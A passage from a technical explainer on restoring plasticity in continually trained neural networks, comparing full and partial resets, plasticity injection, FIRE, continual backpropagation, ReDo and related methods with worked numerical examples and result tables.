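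Agents can recover from a reset because it leaves the replay buffer intact. The buffer records which actions led to which results, and training on that record can rebuild the behaviour the network lost. SAC agents returned to their previous level within a few thousand steps. Performance suffered badly when the researchers periodically emptied the buffer as well. The record need not be complete, since DrQ kept only its latest 100,000 steps.

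How many layers to reset depended on how hard the features were to relearn. SPR did best when only its last layer was reset, probably because the earlier layers, which process the screen, contain much of what it has learned about Atari games. SAC received direct measurements of the simulated body, so its whole network could be reset. Resetting the optimiser's state made almost no difference. Resets still helped when they reused the original random seed, so the problem was not an unlucky set of starting weights.

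### Adding a fresh copy without changing the predictions

After a reset, an agent behaves differently for a while, so it may improve because it explores new situations rather than because its network has regained plasticity. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) first removed exploration by using fixed data. They saved versions of an Atari agent at intervals during training and used each one to build a dataset of game states and later rewards. They then trained a network to predict the rewards in each dataset in turn. The network took longer and longer to lower the training error when it kept its weights from one dataset to the next, but could fit every dataset when it restarted from random weights each time.

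To test agents that do explore, they designed plasticity injection, which adds fresh weights without changing the network's predictions at first. They divide the network into an encoder, which processes the input, and a head, which turns the encoder's features into predictions. They then freeze the old head and add two identical copies of a freshly initialised one. Training changes only the first copy:

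prediction = old head (frozen) + fresh copy 1 (trained) − fresh copy 2 (frozen)

If the old head outputs 7 and each fresh copy outputs 0.3, the prediction is still 7 (7 + 0.3 − 0.3). To raise it to 10, training must bring the first copy's output to 3.3, while the old head's weights can stay fixed. The number of trainable weights stays the same, so extra trainable weights cannot explain any improvement. The encoder continues to learn, so any damage there remains.

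This makes injection useful for diagnosis. In the game Phoenix, an agent whose score had stopped rising doubled it after an injection, which suggests that lost plasticity had been holding it back. In Assault, the score stayed flat. The agent had reached a stage that required an action it had not needed before, so the obstacle was exploration. An injection also made no difference in Robotank, where the agent was still learning normally.

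Injection raised the aggregate score across 57 Atari games by 20% compared with other methods for dealing with plasticity loss during training. It needs no replay buffer to rebuild lost behaviour. However, the network must store and run three heads instead of one, and each further injection would add two more.

### FIRE: the nearest well-conditioned weights

With shrink and perturb, the experimenter has to choose how far to move the weights. The change must be large enough to restore plasticity without erasing useful knowledge. FIRE, which Han and colleagues introduced in February 2026, instead calculates the change for each weight matrix W.

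It measures stability by the squared distance between the old matrix W and the new matrix V, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries:

|W − V|²

They prove that, for weights of a given size, a small distance limits how much the network can change which inputs it represents as similar. The proof gives an upper limit on the change, so a large distance is not necessarily harmful.

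It measures plasticity by how far the new matrix is from preserving the lengths of its inputs:

|VᵀV − I|²

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As the previous section described, a small deviation limits sharp curvature, low feature rank and dormant units. Both measures use only the weights, so FIRE needs no data to calculate them.

FIRE then looks for the matrix closest to W whose deviation is exactly zero. This is a classical problem with a known solution:

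V = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or squeezes its inputs along certain main directions. The formula keeps these directions and sets every singular value to 1.

Take a matrix W with 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, written diag(3, 0.5). Then WᵀW is diag(9, 0.25), and its inverse square root is diag(1/3, 2). Multiplying W by this gives diag(1, 1), the identity. The alternatives compare as follows:

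| New matrix | Squared distance from W | Deviation | Ratio of singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| W itself, diag(3, 0.5) | 0 | 64.56 | 6:1 |
| W shrunk by 0.4, diag(1.2, 0.2) | 3.33 | 1.12 | 6:1 |
| FIRE's solution, diag(1, 1) | 4.25 | 0 | 1:1 |
| A rotation by 90 degrees | 11.25 | 0 | 1:1 |

Shrinking reduces the deviation considerably, but it leaves the 6:1 ratio unchanged, and no shrinking factor can bring the deviation below about 0.94. Adding noise can change the ratio, but only randomly. The rotation, a matrix that a full reset could produce by chance, has the same perfect plasticity score as FIRE's solution but is much further from the old weights.

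Calculating the inverse square root exactly is slow for large matrices, so FIRE approximates the solution with the Newton–Schulz iteration. It first divides W by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 3.04 here, and then repeats the step

X ← 1.5X − 0.5X(XᵀX)

For a diagonal matrix, each step replaces every entry x with 1.5x − 0.5x³, which leaves 1 unchanged and moves smaller positive values towards it. In the example, the larger entry starts at 0.986 and is almost exactly 1 after one step. The smaller starts at 0.164 and reaches 0.52 after three steps, 0.88 after five and 0.999 after seven. A variant in the paper's appendix, 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, brings the smaller entry to about 1 in four steps.

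Five steps were enough for good results in the experiments. A single step gave similar final accuracy, but accuracy dropped noticeably just after the reset. The initial division explains much of this drop. In a 100 by 100 matrix whose singular values are all 1, the division reduces each value to 0.1, and one step raises it only to about 0.15.

In its last step, FIRE rescales each matrix according to how many inputs and outputs the layer has, so that signals keep a suitable size. In vision transformers, Han and colleagues applied FIRE only to the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly different parts of an image influence one another. Applying it to other matrices did not clearly help and sometimes hurt performance.

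Setting all the singular values to 1 also discards information. A direction that the network had learned to suppress, with a singular value of 0.01, ends up as strong as the direction it had amplified most. FIRE doesn't necessarily revive dead units either. The dead ReLU in the previous section had a weight of −1 and inputs between 0 and 1. A one-by-one matrix containing −1 already preserves lengths, so FIRE doesn't change it and the unit stays dead, whereas a full reset would have a good chance of reviving it. The proof about dormant units doesn't cover this case because it assumes that inputs are spread evenly around zero.

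### How FIRE compares with other resets

Han and colleagues tested FIRE on images with two convolutional networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on Tiny ImageNet, and a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. In the warm-start test, each network was trained for 1,000 passes through 10% of the data and then 100 passes through all of it. FIRE did best with both convolutional networks, but with the transformer it did worse than DASH and about as well as shrink and perturb.

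In a second test, the data grew from 10% to 100% in ten stages, and in a third, new classes arrived in 20 phases. FIRE did best or was close to the best method throughout the ten-stage test, and it also did well when new classes arrived. Methods that reset only single units performed poorly overall. The resets differed in how much they disrupted the network and how much computation they needed:

| Method | Accuracy just after a reset | Time per reset | GPU memory |
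|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Sharp drop | Not reported | Not reported |
| DASH | Sharp drop | 69 seconds | 2,834 MB |
| Shrink and perturb | No sharp drop | 0.002 seconds | 27 MB |
| FIRE | Slight drop or none | 0.06 seconds | 55 MB |

Shrink and perturb avoided the drop but usually ended with lower accuracy than FIRE. However, none of these image experiments used data augmentation. If *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* is right, much of the gap that FIRE closed might not arise under standard training.

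The language test used GPT-0.1B, a model with about 100 million weights. Han and colleagues first trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on a mixture of those articles and OpenWebText, a broader collection of web pages. They started separate runs of the second phase from the best version saved in the first phase and from the versions saved after 30,000 and 60,000 training steps. Without a reset, longer training in the first phase led to worse results in the second. FIRE gave the best results and still worked well from the 60,000-step version. Shrink and perturb helped less, although they tuned its strength for each version and always used five steps for FIRE.

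A full reset did worse than no reset in this test, even though the model without a reset had lost some plasticity. The gap shrank as the first phase grew longer, because the old weights became a worse starting point, but the reset model never overtook the other. The old text was still in the training mixture, so the reset model could in principle have relearned everything, but apparently not within the training it had left.

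The reinforcement learning experiments applied each method once, halfway through training, starting from the same saved network and replay buffer. FIRE beat shrink and perturb on three Atari games known for severe plasticity loss. It also beat a full reset on one of them and was competitive with it on the other two. In three tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, shrink and perturb was competitive. Plasticity injection did poorly in both settings, despite its 20% advantage across 57 Atari games in earlier experiments. Those experiments mostly injected once, a quarter of the way through training, and used a different algorithm and many more games, so the results are not directly comparable.

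### When to reset fully and when in part

A full reset helps when the old weights are a poor starting point and relearning is quick compared with the training that remains. SAC agents met both conditions because they had overfitted their early experience and needed only a few thousand steps to recover from each reset, with resets 200,000 steps apart. The language model did not meet either condition well enough, because its old weights still contained much useful knowledge that would take a long time to relearn.

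The same consideration applies when a small model provides the starting weights for a larger one. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) adapted shrink and perturb to this case. They multiplied the small model's weights by 0.4, filled the extra positions in the larger matrices with zeros, and added noise to everything. In tests on language models with up to 1.2 billion weights, doubling the size gave the most reliable gains over training from scratch, and beyond a certain growth factor the small model's weights no longer helped. The advantage was clearest when training used fewer than 20 tokens (pieces of text) per weight, and it diminished with more training. The comparison leaves out the training of the small model, so the method saves training only if that model already exists.

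The drop in performance just after a reset does not reliably predict the final result. Mallik and colleagues compared their method with Net2Net, an older method designed to preserve a small model's predictions when the model is enlarged. Their method does not preserve those predictions, but its enlarged models recovered the small model's performance within a few steps and consistently reached a lower loss than Net2Net's at the sizes compared, up to 610 million weights.

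The drop in performance after a reset matters more when people depend on the system while it learns. After a full reset, a classifier can only guess at first, and a robot may fall over. For reinforcement learning, Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new network on stored experience before it acts, or mixing its actions with those of the old network for a while. Plasticity injection avoids the initial drop but makes the network larger. A partial reset can also leave most weights untouched. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) replaced only the smallest 5% to 25% of a pretrained network's weights before training it on a new task.

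FIRE's small drops do not show that it would preserve old tasks without their data, because Han and colleagues assumed access to past data throughout, which they name as their main limitation. In the two-by-two example, FIRE changes the layer's response to the input (1, 0) from (3, 0) to (1, 0). Later layers trained on the 3 must then adjust, and without old examples there would be no data to adjust them with.

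## Re-initialising only the least useful units or weights

Selective methods keep a running score, called utility, of how much each unit or weight contributes to the network. They re-initialise only those with the lowest scores, to avoid discarding weights that still work.

### Continual backpropagation

The best-known selective method is continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues tested in the same experiments that showed standard networks losing plasticity. It combines ordinary gradient descent with the occasional replacement of a hidden unit. After each training step, the program updates every unit's utility u:

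u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|)

Here h is the unit's output on the current example and v₁ to vₙ are its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if its output is close to zero, if its outgoing weights are small, or both. The program then does the following in each layer:

1. It adds one step to every unit's age.
2. It counts the units older than a maturity threshold, such as 100 steps, multiplies that number by a replacement rate, and adds the result to a counter.
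3. When the counter passes 1, it picks the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the counter.
4. It gives that unit fresh random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its utility and age to zero.

The replacement rate is usually tiny. In the CIFAR-100 experiment it was 0.00001 per step, so a layer with 512 mature units replaced about one unit every 200 steps.

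As in NORACL, the zero outgoing weights stop the new unit from disturbing the next layer. They also give the unit a utility of zero, so without the age threshold it would be the next to be replaced.

### One replacement in a three-unit layer

Suppose three ReLU units feed a single output. The maturity threshold is 100 steps and the replacement rate is 0.01, far higher than in real use. On the current example, the layer looks like this:

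| Unit | Output | Outgoing weight | Contribution | Utility | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 5,000 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 5,000 |
| C | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 51 |

The network outputs 2 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 2.13. With two mature units, the counter rises by 0.02 per step, and it has just passed 1. Unit C has the lowest utility but is too young to replace, so the program replaces unit B. B's outgoing weight becomes 0, so the network's output drops to 2.03.

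Suppose the new B outputs 0.8 on this example and the target is 3. The error is −0.97, so the gradient for B's outgoing weight is −0.97 × 0.8, or about −0.78. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises that weight from 0 to 0.078. B's incoming weights don't change in this step, because their gradient is proportional to the outgoing weight, which starts at 0. They can change from the second step on. B is learning again, although its utility after the second step is only about 0.0006.

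The output dropped by 0.1 because the replacement removed the old B's contribution. Setting the new unit's outgoing weights to zero leaves the output unchanged only if the old unit contributed nothing, as is the case for a dead unit. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reduces the drop by adding the removed unit's average contribution to the constant terms, or biases, of the next layer. If the old B's output averaged 0.4, the bias would rise by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the output would fall only to 2.11.

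That version also measures utility differently. It counts only how far a unit's output departs from its average, since a bias can replace a constant output. It then divides the result by the size of the incoming weights, because a unit with small incoming weights can change faster. The 2024 formula leaves out both steps.

### How well continual backpropagation works

Dohare and colleagues compared it with standard training and with shrink and perturb, which in these experiments made a small change at every training step:

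| Test | Standard training | Shrink and perturb | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual ImageNet, 5,000 tasks | Severe decline | No lasting decline | No decline, highest accuracy |
| CIFAR-100, five new classes at a time | 5% below a fresh network at the end | Smaller loss | No loss, 76.13% on all 100 classes |
| Permuted MNIST, 800 tasks | Steady decline | Almost no decline, many dead units | No decline, almost no dead units |

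On Continual ImageNet, L2 regularisation alone also preserved plasticity, so replacing units wasn't essential there. A network that started afresh on every task would have been almost as accurate but would have learned more slowly. On the 5,000th task, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a fresh network.

In the reinforcement-learning test with constant floor friction, the simulated ant kept improving for 50 million steps when trained with continual backpropagation and weak L2 regularisation. L2 alone prevented a decline only at ten times that strength, which also kept the agent from finding better ways to walk. The success should be credited to the combination, because continual backpropagation without L2 was very sensitive to its settings.

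Replacing units does not help when something other than lost plasticity limits the agent. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), adding continual backpropagation to TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, generally did not improve performance on simulated-robot tasks. The paper concludes that stability was the bottleneck in these tasks.

### Choosing units by how inactive they are

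ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", looks only at how active a unit is. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a unit's score as

score = average size of the unit's output / average size for its whole layer

At regular intervals, ReDo replaces every unit whose score is at or below a threshold, typically 0.1. As in continual backpropagation, each new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

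The two methods can select different units. If the outputs in the three-unit example are typical, the layer's average is 1.17 and the scores are 1.71, 0.43 and 0.86. ReDo would replace none of the units, whereas continual backpropagation replaced B. ReDo also ignores outgoing weights, so it would keep a very active unit that has little effect on the next layer. But ReDo has no replacement quota, while continual backpropagation eventually replaces a unit even if all of them are useful.

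Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo with DQN on 17 Atari games, with five runs per game. When they raised the number of updates per step from 0.25 to as many as 2, DQN's performance collapsed without ReDo but improved with it. Making the network two or four times as wide hardly changed the share of dormant units and helped much less than ReDo.

Other experiments support choosing dormant units to recycle. Deleting these units during training didn't affect performance, so they were contributing nothing. Recycling random units or the most active ones instead made performance collapse.

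It is less clear which of the two scores is better. Sokar and colleagues found that the utility from continual backpropagation worked no better than their own score. In a preliminary test on the ant, however, Dohare and colleagues found that ReDo with L2 did worse than L2 alone. The two groups used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Testing each unit against its own past

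Healthy units can differ greatly in how often they are active. One may respond to half of all examples, and another, which detects something rare, to one in a hundred. Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, therefore judge each unit by its own past activity. If a healthy unit is active on a share p of examples, the probability that it stays silent for a examples in a row is

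(1 − p)ᵃ

Their method resets a unit once this probability falls to a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, the program resets the first unit after 7 silent examples, since 0.5⁷ is about 0.8%, and the second after 459. A fixed limit of 100 silent examples would be far too long for the first unit and too short for the second, which has a 37% chance of staying silent that long when nothing is wrong with it. The program estimates p from the average gap between a unit's recent activations.

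Farias and Jozefiak tested the method on four sequences of tasks. The table gives the average accuracy over the last tenth of the tasks, with Adam as the optimiser:

| Method | Permuted MNIST | MNIST, random labels | CIFAR-10, random labels | Continual ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 64% | 11% | 15% | 58% |
| ReDo | 85% | 67% | 74% | 80% |
| Continual backpropagation | 88% | 95% | 33% | 82% |
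| Shrink and perturb | 88% | 96% | 97% | 81% |
| Self-normalised resets | 88% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

Self-normalised resets scored highest or joint highest on every test, but shrink and perturb came within two percentage points on three of them. Continual backpropagation's score of 33% seems to depend on the optimiser, because it reached 96% on the same test with plain gradient descent.

The method's larger advantage may be that it is easier to tune. Making shrink and perturb or continual backpropagation ten times as strong as its best setting could reduce performance by 72 percentage points or more. Changing the cut-off for self-normalised resets reduced performance by at most two points on all but one test. The comparison is not quite even, though, because Farias and Jozefiak varied the cut-off only within the range of values that had worked best on at least one test.

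They also proved that, for a single ReLU unit learning to imitate another, resets can succeed where L2 regularisation fails. If an adversary chooses the target after seeing the unit's starting weights, gradient descent can fail permanently, even with L2. Resetting the unit whenever it becomes almost inactive makes the average error shrink towards zero. The result shows that resets can be necessary, but a large network has many other units that could take over from a stuck one.

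### Replacing single weights

Replacing a unit changes all of its incoming and outgoing weights at once, which is a big change in a layer with only ten units. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, proposed selective weight re-initialisation, which replaces weights one by one. In its most successful form, the utility of a weight w with gradient g is

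utility = |w × g|

A weight's utility is the size of the weight multiplied by the size of its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has a utility of 0.01, while a smaller weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 1 has a utility of 0.1. At regular intervals, the program gives a new random value to every weight whose utility is below a chosen fraction of the layer's average.

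The estimate can be far too low for a weight that has converged. If the loss is ½(w − 1)² and w has reached 1, the gradient is zero and so is the estimated utility, but setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by 0.5. Gradients from small batches of examples are rarely exactly zero, which probably gives such weights some protection from re-initialisation.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 permuted MNIST tasks, with 30 runs each. The networks had three hidden layers of either 100 or 10 units, with or without layer normalisation:

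| Network | Replacing weights | Replacing units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units per layer | Stable | Stable with both methods |
| 100 units, layer normalisation | Stable | Continual backpropagation lost plasticity, and ReDo was less accurate |
| 10 units per layer | Stable | Accuracy fell after the first few tasks, then levelled off |
| 10 units, layer normalisation | Stable | Steep fall |

Replacing weights worked better than replacing units in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation probably causes trouble for unit replacement because setting a new unit's outgoing weights to zero no longer isolates it. Suppose three units have pre-activations of 4, 0 and 2. Normalising them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 turns the first into 1.22. If replacing the third unit changes its pre-activation from 2 to −1, the first unit's normalised value becomes 1.39, although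 its own weights haven't changed. The new unit therefore affects the next layer through its neighbours.

Selective weight re-initialisation worked poorly when a weight's utility was measured only by its size, and it usually failed to preserve plasticity when weights were reset to zero instead of to random values. L2 regularisation was a strong competitor, but selective weight re-initialisation matched or beat it in three of the four settings.

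### Transformers

Transformers pose a further problem for methods that replace units, because their attention layers have no hidden units to replace. Farias and Jozefiak trained a vision transformer on 500 Continual ImageNet tasks and measured its training accuracy over the last 50:

| Method | Training accuracy |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 64% |
| ReDo | 64% |
| Self-normalised resets | 66% |
| Continual backpropagation | 70% |
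| L2 regularisation | 81% |
| L2 towards the initial weights | 92% |
| Self-normalised resets, with L2 on the attention weights | 93% |

Without L2, the attention weights kept growing even when the program reset units elsewhere. Resets alone again hardly helped in a small transformer that learned Shakespeare's *The Tempest* with the vocabulary reshuffled for each task. L2 cut the final loss from about 3.0 to 0.3, and adding self-normalised resets lowered it to 0.26. Resets may matter more in larger models. Farias and Jozefiak made the model 16 times larger and gave it more text. With L2 alone, about a third of its units were inactive at any time. When they added resets, almost none were.

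Selective weight re-initialisation resets individual weights, which every layer has, so it can be applied directly to attention layers. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tried it on a vision transformer that learned the CIFAR-100 classes five at a time. They first had to fix the network's layer normalisation, because the learned factor that rescales each normalised value had shrunk drastically, which also shrank the gradients passing back through the layer. Writing the factor as 1 + γ, where γ is the number the network learns, reduced the final gap to a freshly trained network from almost 10% to 4%.

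With this fix, replacing weights narrowed but did not close the remaining gap. Continual backpropagation and ReDo, which the researchers applied only to the fully connected layers, kept pace for 19 of the 20 tasks but became unstable on the last. Without the fix, none of the re-initialisation methods narrowed the gap.

### Moving units part of the way

Continual backpropagation, ReDo and self-normalised resets either replace a unit completely or leave it alone. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, argue that such abrupt changes can destabilise reinforcement learning, where a worse policy also collects worse data. Their method moves units a small part of the way towards fresh weights:

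- new incoming weight = (1 − r) × old weight + r × fresh random weight
- new outgoing weight = (1 − r) × old weight

The fraction r depends on the unit's utility u, which is the size of the gradients for its incoming weights relative to the layer's average, smoothed over time:

r = R × min(1, 2 / (1 + e^(16(u − 1))))

With the default maximum R of 0.015, each reset moves all units of average or below-average utility 1.5% of the way towards their reset values, however low their utility. A unit 10% above average moves 0.5%, and one 50% above average moves about 0.001%. In the three-unit example, such a reset would lower B's outgoing weight from 0.2 to 0.197 instead of to 0. If training didn't change the weight, it would take about 46 resets to halve it.

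McCutcheon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction of the floor every 20 million. They ran each method 15 times, using PPO with the Adam optimiser. One of the competitors, ReGraMa, also chooses units by the size of their gradients but replaces them completely. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs:

| Method | Peak score | Final score |
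|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 8,034 | −1,921 |
| Shrink and perturb | 7,812 | −341 |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 |
| ReGraMa | 6,804 | 4,635 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| Calibrated partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |

All the methods that replaced units completely ended well below their peaks, and their gradients fluctuated more than those under partial resets. McCutcheon and colleagues counted a collapse whenever the score dropped at least 8,000 points below an earlier peak and stayed there for 4 million steps. Only partial resets had no collapses. With a limit of 10,000 points, ReDo and ReGraMa had none either, but their peaks were so low that they could hardly fall that far. With a more informative limit of 4,000 points, partial resets still had no collapses, while Adam and each of the full-replacement methods collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

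This is good evidence that the method is more stable on this task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of partial resets. ReGraMa is the closest comparison, but it also doesn't smooth its utility scores over time. The researchers also deliberately gave the agents little experience between updates, and with more experience, Adam collapsed later.

On a simulated humanoid with changing friction, partial resets finished with 4,611 points and ReGraMa with 4,001. On 200 permuted MNIST tasks, every method except plain Adam did about equally well. Partial resets may therefore matter most in reinforcement learning.

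### What utility scores can miss

Most of these methods need careful tuning. The best ReDo threshold was 0.1 in Sokar and colleagues' Atari experiments, but McCutcheon and colleagues chose 0.65 for the ant and 0.0001 for a sequence of robot-arm tasks. They searched a different range for each, but 0.65 was the top of the first range and 0.0001 was the bottom of the second, so the ideal thresholds probably do differ a lot. At 0.65, ReDo replaces even units that are almost two-thirds as active as the average, which can hardly be called dormant.

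The right score also depends on the type of unit. A saturated tanh unit always outputs a value near 1 or −1, so continual backpropagation gives it a high utility if its outgoing weights are large. The method would then protect a unit that can barely learn, because at an output of 0.99 only about 2% of the gradient passes back through it. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) therefore changes the formula for tanh networks to favour less saturated units. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their utility is a heuristic. It measures a unit's effect on the next layer, and that effect may have little influence on the network's final output.

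Restoring a network's ability to fit new data does not necessarily make it generalise better. Dohare and colleagues say it is unclear whether losing the ability to fit new data and losing the ability to generalise have the same cause. Continual backpropagation maintained test accuracy on Continual ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but methods that reset individual units did poorly in the image experiments with FIRE. The evidence for self-normalised resets comes mostly from training accuracy, although smaller tests on unseen examples gave a similar ranking of methods.

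These scores reflect only recent data, which is their most serious limitation for continual learning. Suppose unit A in the three-unit example detects wheels, and the next task has no pictures of wheels. Its output falls to zero, and its utility shrinks by 1% per step, from 1.90 to below 0.12 in about 275 steps. A now scores lower than B did, so the program may replace it, even though it was essential to the old task. If that happens and wheels appear again later, the network will have to relearn how to detect them.

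For this reason, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect replacing units or weights to make forgetting worse. In most of the supervised tests above, old tasks rarely or never returned, or the old images stayed in the training data, so the results provide little evidence of how much networks forget under these methods. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term measure of utility that would record which units had been useful in the past.

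## Keeping old tasks while re-initialising

Combining re-initialisation with a consolidation penalty can work, but mainly for weights that the penalty barely constrains. The penalty is meant to hold the weights that old tasks need, while re-initialisation is meant to restore the network's ability to learn.

### Why a reset weight returns

In the earlier one-weight example, training brought a reset weight back to its resting point. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − η(h + λF), so weights that the penalty holds more firmly return faster. With h = 1, λF = 9 and η = 0.05, the distance halves at each step, so less than 0.1% of the reset remains after ten steps. With λF = 0.01, about 60% remains after ten steps.

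The same is true of many weights together, as long as both the loss and the penalty are quadratic. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) gives the total movement away from the anchor under elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as −M⁻¹g, where g is the new task's gradient and M is the curvature of its loss plus that of the penalty. The formula does not include the starting point of training. Neither does the solution Raghunathan and colleagues derive for the random-pattern model, which depends only on the old weights and the new data. A reset persists only in directions where neither the loss nor the penalty curves, and in this approximation neither task depends on the weights' values along those directions.

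To make a reset last, the experimenter must also change the anchor or the importance. Suppose task A's optimum is 0, task B's is 1, λ = 1, F = 9, and the reset moves the weight to 5:

| Change to the penalty | Final weight | Rise in task A's loss | Task B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| Anchor moved to 5 | 4.6 | 95.2 | 6.48 |
| Importance set to 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Importance set to 0, without a reset | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |

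Moving only the anchor is the worst choice, because the penalty then holds the weight near a random value that suits neither task. Setting the importance to zero lets the network learn task B but makes it worse at task A. The last two rows are identical, so the whole effect came from removing the penalty and none from the fresh value.

### What a reset costs the old task

Near the anchor, changing a weight by Δ raises task A's loss by about

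½FΔ²

Changing the weight by 0.5 raises the loss on task A by about 0.00125 if F = 0.01, 0.125 if F = 1, and 12.4 if F = 99. With the usual classification loss, a rise of 0.00125 lowers the probability the network typically gives to the correct answer by about 0.1%, while a rise of 12.4 would divide it by more than 200,000. The formula isn't accurate for such a large change, but the network would clearly fail at task A until training restored the weight.

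Randomly resetting several weights at once can increase the old-task loss by more or less than the sum of the increases from resetting each weight alone. In the two-weight model, raising both weights by 0.5 increases the loss by 0.5, twice the sum of the separate increases, while equal and opposite changes leave the loss unchanged.

Errors in F also matter more for a reset than for a penalty. Liu and Chang showed that confident predictions can make the measured importance about 100 times too small, so a weight with a true importance of 1 would appear to have an importance of 0.01. Under a penalty, such a weight is free to move but may not need to. Re-initialising every weight with a low F certainly moves it, and a change of 0.5 raises the old-task loss by 0.125 instead of the expected 0.00125.

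Re-initialisation helps with weights that are free to change but receive no useful gradient. If a weight is important to an old task, re-initialising it causes forgetting.

### Where real networks differ

The loss of a real network is not quadratic and can have several minima, so resetting a weight can help it escape a poor solution if the penalty on it is weak. Suppose task B's loss for one weight is ¼(θ² − 1)² − 0.1θ, which has two minima, near −1 and 1, with the one near 1 slightly deeper. If the anchor is −1 and λF = 0.05, training from the anchor stops at about −0.95, where the combined loss is 0.097. Resetting the weight to 0.5 lets it reach 1, where the combined loss is 0. But if λF is 1 or more, the penalty removes the second minimum, and the weight ends up near −1 from any starting point.

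Resets are also riskier because they can activate units that were silent on old tasks. The dead ReLU from earlier has an outgoing weight of −1. If it is silent on all of task A's inputs, its weights have zero importance, and the formula predicts that resetting them won't raise task A's loss. But if the program resets the incoming weight to 1 and the bias to 0, the unit starts responding to task A's inputs. For an input of 1, it changes the network's output by −1, and if the old answer was correct, the squared-error loss rises from 0 to 0.5. The formula misses this increase because F is measured at the anchor, where the unit is silent, and doesn't measure the unit's effect once it is active.

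The values of the initial weights can also affect how well a penalty works. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) studies a small student network that learns two tasks in turn. When the student's units had not specialised during the first task, EWC failed to identify which ones to protect. With a penalty strength of 1, the student forgot little but learned nothing further, and with a strength of 0.000001 it showed catastrophic forgetting. The paper links specialisation to the initial weights, so the scale of re-initialised weights might affect how well a network can separate later tasks.

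### Re-initialising only unused units

*Continual Learning with Node-Importance based Adaptive Group Sparse Regularization* (Jung, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) deals directly with the problem of revived units. It measures importance per unit instead of per weight. After each task, a unit's new importance is 0.9 times its old importance plus its average output on the task's data. An importance of exactly zero means the unit has been silent on all the training data so far.

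During the next task, the method treats the two kinds of unit differently. For a unit with zero importance, it adds a penalty proportional to the length of the vector of incoming weights. This pushes units that the new task does not need to exactly zero, which saves them for later. For every other unit, it adds

λ × importance × |w − w*|

where w is the vector of the unit's incoming weights and w* is its anchor. This distance is not squared, so the pull does not fade near the anchor as it does in EWC.

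After each pass through the data, the program moves a unit's incoming weights back towards the anchor by the learning rate times λ times the unit's importance, stopping if they reach it. With a learning rate of 0.001, λ = 400 and an importance of 0.5, the weights move back by up to 0.2. Weights that have moved 0.15 return exactly to the anchor, while weights that have moved 0.5 end up 0.3 away. The method can therefore freeze important units completely without a separate rule for choosing them.

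After the task, the program re-initialises the unused units in two steps:

1. It sets their outgoing weights to zero and keeps them there for all future tasks.
2. It gives a random selection of the unused units fresh incoming weights. This step can overwrite some of the zeros from step 1.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose unit P is unused, and the next layer contains an important unit Q and an unused unit R. Step 1 cuts P's connections to both. If the program selects R in step 2, R gets fresh incoming weights, including one from P. P can then help with a new task through R, but it can never disturb Q.

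Jung and colleagues compared the method with EWC and Memory Aware Synapses on five sequences of image tasks, with five runs each. The network had a separate set of outputs for each task, so it never had to tell classes from different tasks apart. The figures are average accuracies over all the tasks:

| Sequence | EWC | Memory Aware Synapses | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 60.2% | 61.5% | 64.1% |
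| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 72.1% | 76.1% |
| Omniglot, 50 alphabets | 76.0% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| CUB-200, 10 tasks of 20 bird species | 80.5% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| Eight different image datasets | 52.2% | 41.5% | 57.7% |

The margins on Omniglot and CUB-200 are small, and EWC's result on Omniglot varied enormously between runs.

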